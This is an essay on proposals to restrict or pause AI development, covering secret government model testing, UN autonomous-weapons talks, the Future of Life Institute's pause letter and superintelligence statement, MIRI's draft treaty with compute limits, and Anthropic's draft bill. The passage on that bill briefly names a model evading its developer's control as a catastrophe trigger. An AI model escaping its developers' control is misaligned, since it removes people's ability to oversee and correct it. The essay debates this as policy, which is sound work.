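In late 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him that the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, and that it could do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it had to. Andreessen, who had backed Donald Trump in that year's election, was recounting private meetings. Sam Altman disputed his account but could speak only for the meetings he had attended.

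The history in the story is partly right. The US kept research on controlled fusion secret until 1958, so a branch of physics was closed to outsiders for several years. But Britain and the Soviet Union were working on fusion too, and the secrecy ended when all three presented their results at a conference in Geneva. Most physics stayed open throughout. Restricted Data covered weapons, their materials and nuclear energy, and physicists kept publishing about particles, stars and semiconductors.

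Mathematics would be harder to keep secret, because by 2024 textbooks and university courses all over the world taught the methods behind AI. Andreessen says he raised this objection at the time. The government could restrict new results, as the NSA's proposals for cryptography would, but it could not make widely known results secret again. Those proposals are much narrower than the plan Andreessen described, and they came from the administration he had supported.

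### Secret tests and withheld models

In 2026 the White House also arranged for AI companies to voluntarily submit new models to the government for testing before release. Some of the testing is classified, which is reasonable because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a military network may contain information that the testers want to protect.

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several, which he did not name. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and did not know why officials kept it quiet. If his account is right, companies are treating a refusal as binding even though they volunteered for the test.

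The need to hide test questions doesn't explain this silence, because the government could announce that it had held back a model without revealing what the model did. VandeHei was fairly relaxed about the government's role and called the cooperation on encryption smart and proactive. He also thought that no other federal agency had the skills and staff to test the best models. That makes the NSA a natural examiner, but it also means that few others in government could tell when the NSA was wrong.

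The companies also hold back models voluntarily. They usually keep a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, in-house for a while before customers can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses they reported using unreleased models, so their staff had learned something important with tools that nobody outside could buy.

This resembles life inside the bureau, where employees use machines that the public has never seen. But the companies built their models rather than confiscating them, and they generally want to sell them. Their lead is also far shorter, since an American laboratory may be only a few months ahead of its Chinese rivals. Unlike the inventors imprisoned at Hibernity, their employees can resign and join a competitor.

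The safety reason for withholding technology is clearest in computer security. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in that field, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned to release Astra widely but limit its strongest security abilities to trusted testers at first. A model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Giving defenders early access lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them.

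That reason applies much better to defensive work than to other things a company might do with a private model, such as speeding up its own research or getting ahead of competitors. The company also chooses the trusted testers. A hospital it leaves out has to wait for someone else to find and fix the flaws in its software, and has no obvious place to appeal.

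## Public proposals to ban or pause kinds of AI

Eight months before *Influx* came out, Suarez (2013) gave a TEDGlobal talk called *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*. In it he called for an international treaty to ban developing or deploying killer robots, meaning weapons that decide by themselves to kill people.

### Suarez's case against killer robots

In Amara's transcript of the talk, Suarez argues that the weapons a society fights with affect how it shares power. In 1400 a few lords with armour and castles could dominate everyone else. Gunpowder made armour and castles obsolete, so the size of an army mattered more, and rulers who depended on ordinary people began to share power with them. Robotic weapons would let very few people wage war, which Suarez feared could reverse five centuries of movement towards democracy. This history is simplified, since plenty of dictators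 have raised mass armies. But soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with robots would not face that risk.

Suarez saw three pressures pushing armies towards autonomous weapons. American drones recorded 71 hours of surveillance video in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011, far more than people could watch, so software would have to choose which footage they saw. Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, so the drone needs to be able to operate without one. The strongest pressure was deniability, because investigators might never learn who had sent a robot built from copied designs. He also warned that phone and social media data show who organises a political movement, so a government could kill the leaders before their ideas spread.

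Suarez still wanted people to have the benefits of unarmed drones. Each machine would carry a cryptographically signed identity from the factory, much as a car has a number plate. Anyone could download an app showing which robots were nearby, now or in the past. Cities would fly their own drones to spot rogue machines and alert a human. In high-security areas, these drones might catch an intruder and drag it to a bomb disposal site. Suarez doesn't mention that a public history of every self-driving car's movements would reveal where its passengers had been.

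Suarez's proposed treaty is consistent with *Influx*, because killer robots could give other small groups the kind of unmatched power the bureau has. The treaty would be public and would apply to governments too. It goes further than the licences and isotope controls he accepted in his 2014 interviews, because it would ban development altogether. He expected autocrats and criminals to build the weapons anyway, and mainly suggested the civic drones as a defence.

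### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

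The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of those countries can block them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners complained of two more years of delay.

The consensus rule gives countries that build the weapons a veto over limits on them. Campaigners against landmines avoided this problem in the 1990s by negotiating a separate treaty that banned the mines, but the US, Russia and China never joined it.

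### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

Other campaigners want to halt development of the most capable general-purpose AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted a "verifiable" pause and asked governments to impose one if the labs refused. Fortune (2023) reported that they did not explain how to verify it.

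They also gave no measure of "more powerful". No leading lab paused, and Musk started an AI company of his own that year.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

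More than 50,000 people signed a statement calling for superintelligence not to be built for now, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety. In the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

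Unlike Hedrick's test of readiness, both conditions depend on people outside whatever body enforces the prohibition. But the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough, so supporters and opponents could argue for years over whether the conditions had been met.

### The draft international agreement

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

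They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The draft therefore limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, used about three times that many.

Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Developers would have to give inspectors access to their code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 operations. Medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests could get exemptions.

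Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Countries would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, while inspectors used cameras and power measurements to check that nobody was training a new one.

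A council initially made up of the US and China would govern the agreement, and both countries would have a veto. In an emergency, a technical body could change the limits immediately, but the changes would expire after thirty days unless the council approved them. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls and possibly sanctions. If those failed, the draft would allow pre-emptive action in self-defence.

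The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project.

### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

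Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Suppose a result takes 10^26 operations today, and the number needed falls sixfold each year. It reaches the draft's limit of 10^24 when 6^t = 100, so t is log 100 / log 6, or about 2.57 years. After that, a developer could legally train a model that would have been far over the limit when the treaty began. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, this takes 4.2 years.

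The starting figure is realistic. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If the sixfold trend continues, developers could match some of 2026's frontier models with under 10^24 operations by mid-2029.

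In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10^26.

Enforcers could respond by lowering the limit sixfold every year. The ban would start at about 1.7 × 10^23 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. The chip limit would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and less than half of one after two. After three years it would be less than a tenth of an H100, which a good gaming computer can match. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

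The alternative is to stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. The draft restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training that can be spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish work that the technical body classed as prohibited. Officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Each country would also have to build secure systems for "reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries".

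This is where a public pause most resembles the bureau. A mathematician who happened to find a way to train models with a tenth of the compute would have to report it and might never be able to publish it. Scher and colleagues cite born-secret nuclear information and patent secrecy orders as precedents. They also cite the US programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as evidence that governments can control researchers by paying them well. Hedrick first tries a similar approach with Grady.

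But the mathematician would at least know the rule, and she could ask the technical body to clarify or change it, or work on something else. The draft also includes protection and asylum for people who report violations. The punishments might still be severe, since a footnote suggests that governments could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

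The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the US and China, which presumably includes reports of accidental discoveries. The two countries best placed to build a superintelligence would each collect the forbidden methods, and could use them if the agreement collapsed. But a research ban that worked would slow the sixfold trend, so the compute limit would not have to fall as quickly.

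Some lab researchers would rather limit a measure of the model itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken this limit in the same way, because they would lower the loss. But Kaplan, who wants to collaborate on such measures, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

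In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose checking how companies divide their compute. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20%. They think companies could cheat a basic version of these checks, but that better auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026 would keep a model legal unless the government persuaded a court to block it. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom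 the labs could pay, would report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe, but proving that the danger is imminent would often be hard, because someone might misuse a model years after its release. If the developer had published the weights, a later court order could not recall the downloaded copies.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal think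 tank LawAI expected this to create a market for cheap, undemanding audits. The bill would also override some state laws.

Hashim thought the draft was better than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Grady never gets the kind of outside check that a court provides. But judges can provide that check without approving every block in advance. A law could let an agency suspend a model for a few weeks and require a judge to review the decision quickly, so that the public would not be exposed to the risk during the legal dispute.

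### The five tests applied

| Proposal | Is the rule public? | Who can overrule the restrictor? | Does the restrictor keep using the technology? | What happens to inventors? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suarez's treaty | Yes | Not specified | No, the ban covers governments | They can build unarmed drones | No end date |
| 2023 letter | Yes | Not specified | Everyone keeps existing models | No penalties proposed | Six months or longer |
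| 2025 statement | Yes | Not specified | Superintelligence does not exist yet | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft agreement | Yes, but some discoveries stay secret | The US or China can veto decisions | Existing models stay in use, and both governments learn of forbidden methods | Monitoring, and penalties for forbidden research | Safety conditions, perhaps after decades |
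| Anthropic's draft bill | It would be, if passed | A federal court decides first | The bill blocks models and does not confiscate them | They can keep working | Presumably the end of the imminent risk |

The draft agreement does worst on the second test. The vetoes protect the US and China from each other, but they do little for a researcher in France or Nigeria who thinks the technical body has misclassified her work. She can ask the body to reconsider, but otherwise depends on whatever courts her country provides.

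Because the council needs consensus to act, either country could also use its veto to keep the restrictions in place after scientists were satisfied, unless the other country withdrew. An independent panel with the power to declare the safety conditions met would reduce that risk.

### Objections and replies

Critics could use Suarez's argument about killer robots against a pause, because the draft agreement gives two governments great power over a technology that everybody uses. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the controls, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This assumes that those people could control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to do that, so their reply mainly persuades readers who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

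Surveillance is a related worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so governments would not need to watch everyone. They favour methods such as interviews, and suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control. They note that the US already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications. These precedents show that the controls are feasible, but they won't reassure anyone who shares Suarez's fear of secret power. The proposed monitoring is much narrower than Bostrom's Panopticon, at least while dangerous training still needs large clusters.

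If the US paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the US and China paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want worldwide enforcement. They think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of under 100 could be quite hard to find. Secret work on algorithms would be even harder to detect, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do it.

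The authors acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign, but expected leaders to act once they understood the danger. There is some reason to doubt this, because the US would not accept binding rules for even one class of weapon in the Geneva talks. The authors suggested starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and building up to the full agreement.

Another objection is that people usually adapt to dangerous technologies by building defences, much as Suarez thinks society adapted to the portable camera. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even a good defence may arrive too late.

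A pause would also give up benefits. The draft would probably have made it illegal to train the general-purpose models that proved famous conjectures in 2026. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep existing models and develop specialised AI for medicine, and that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. That is a strong argument if the estimate is roughly right and a pause would greatly reduce the danger, but neither is certain.

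The downsides of a pause also depend on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last much longer because nobody knows how long solving alignment will take.
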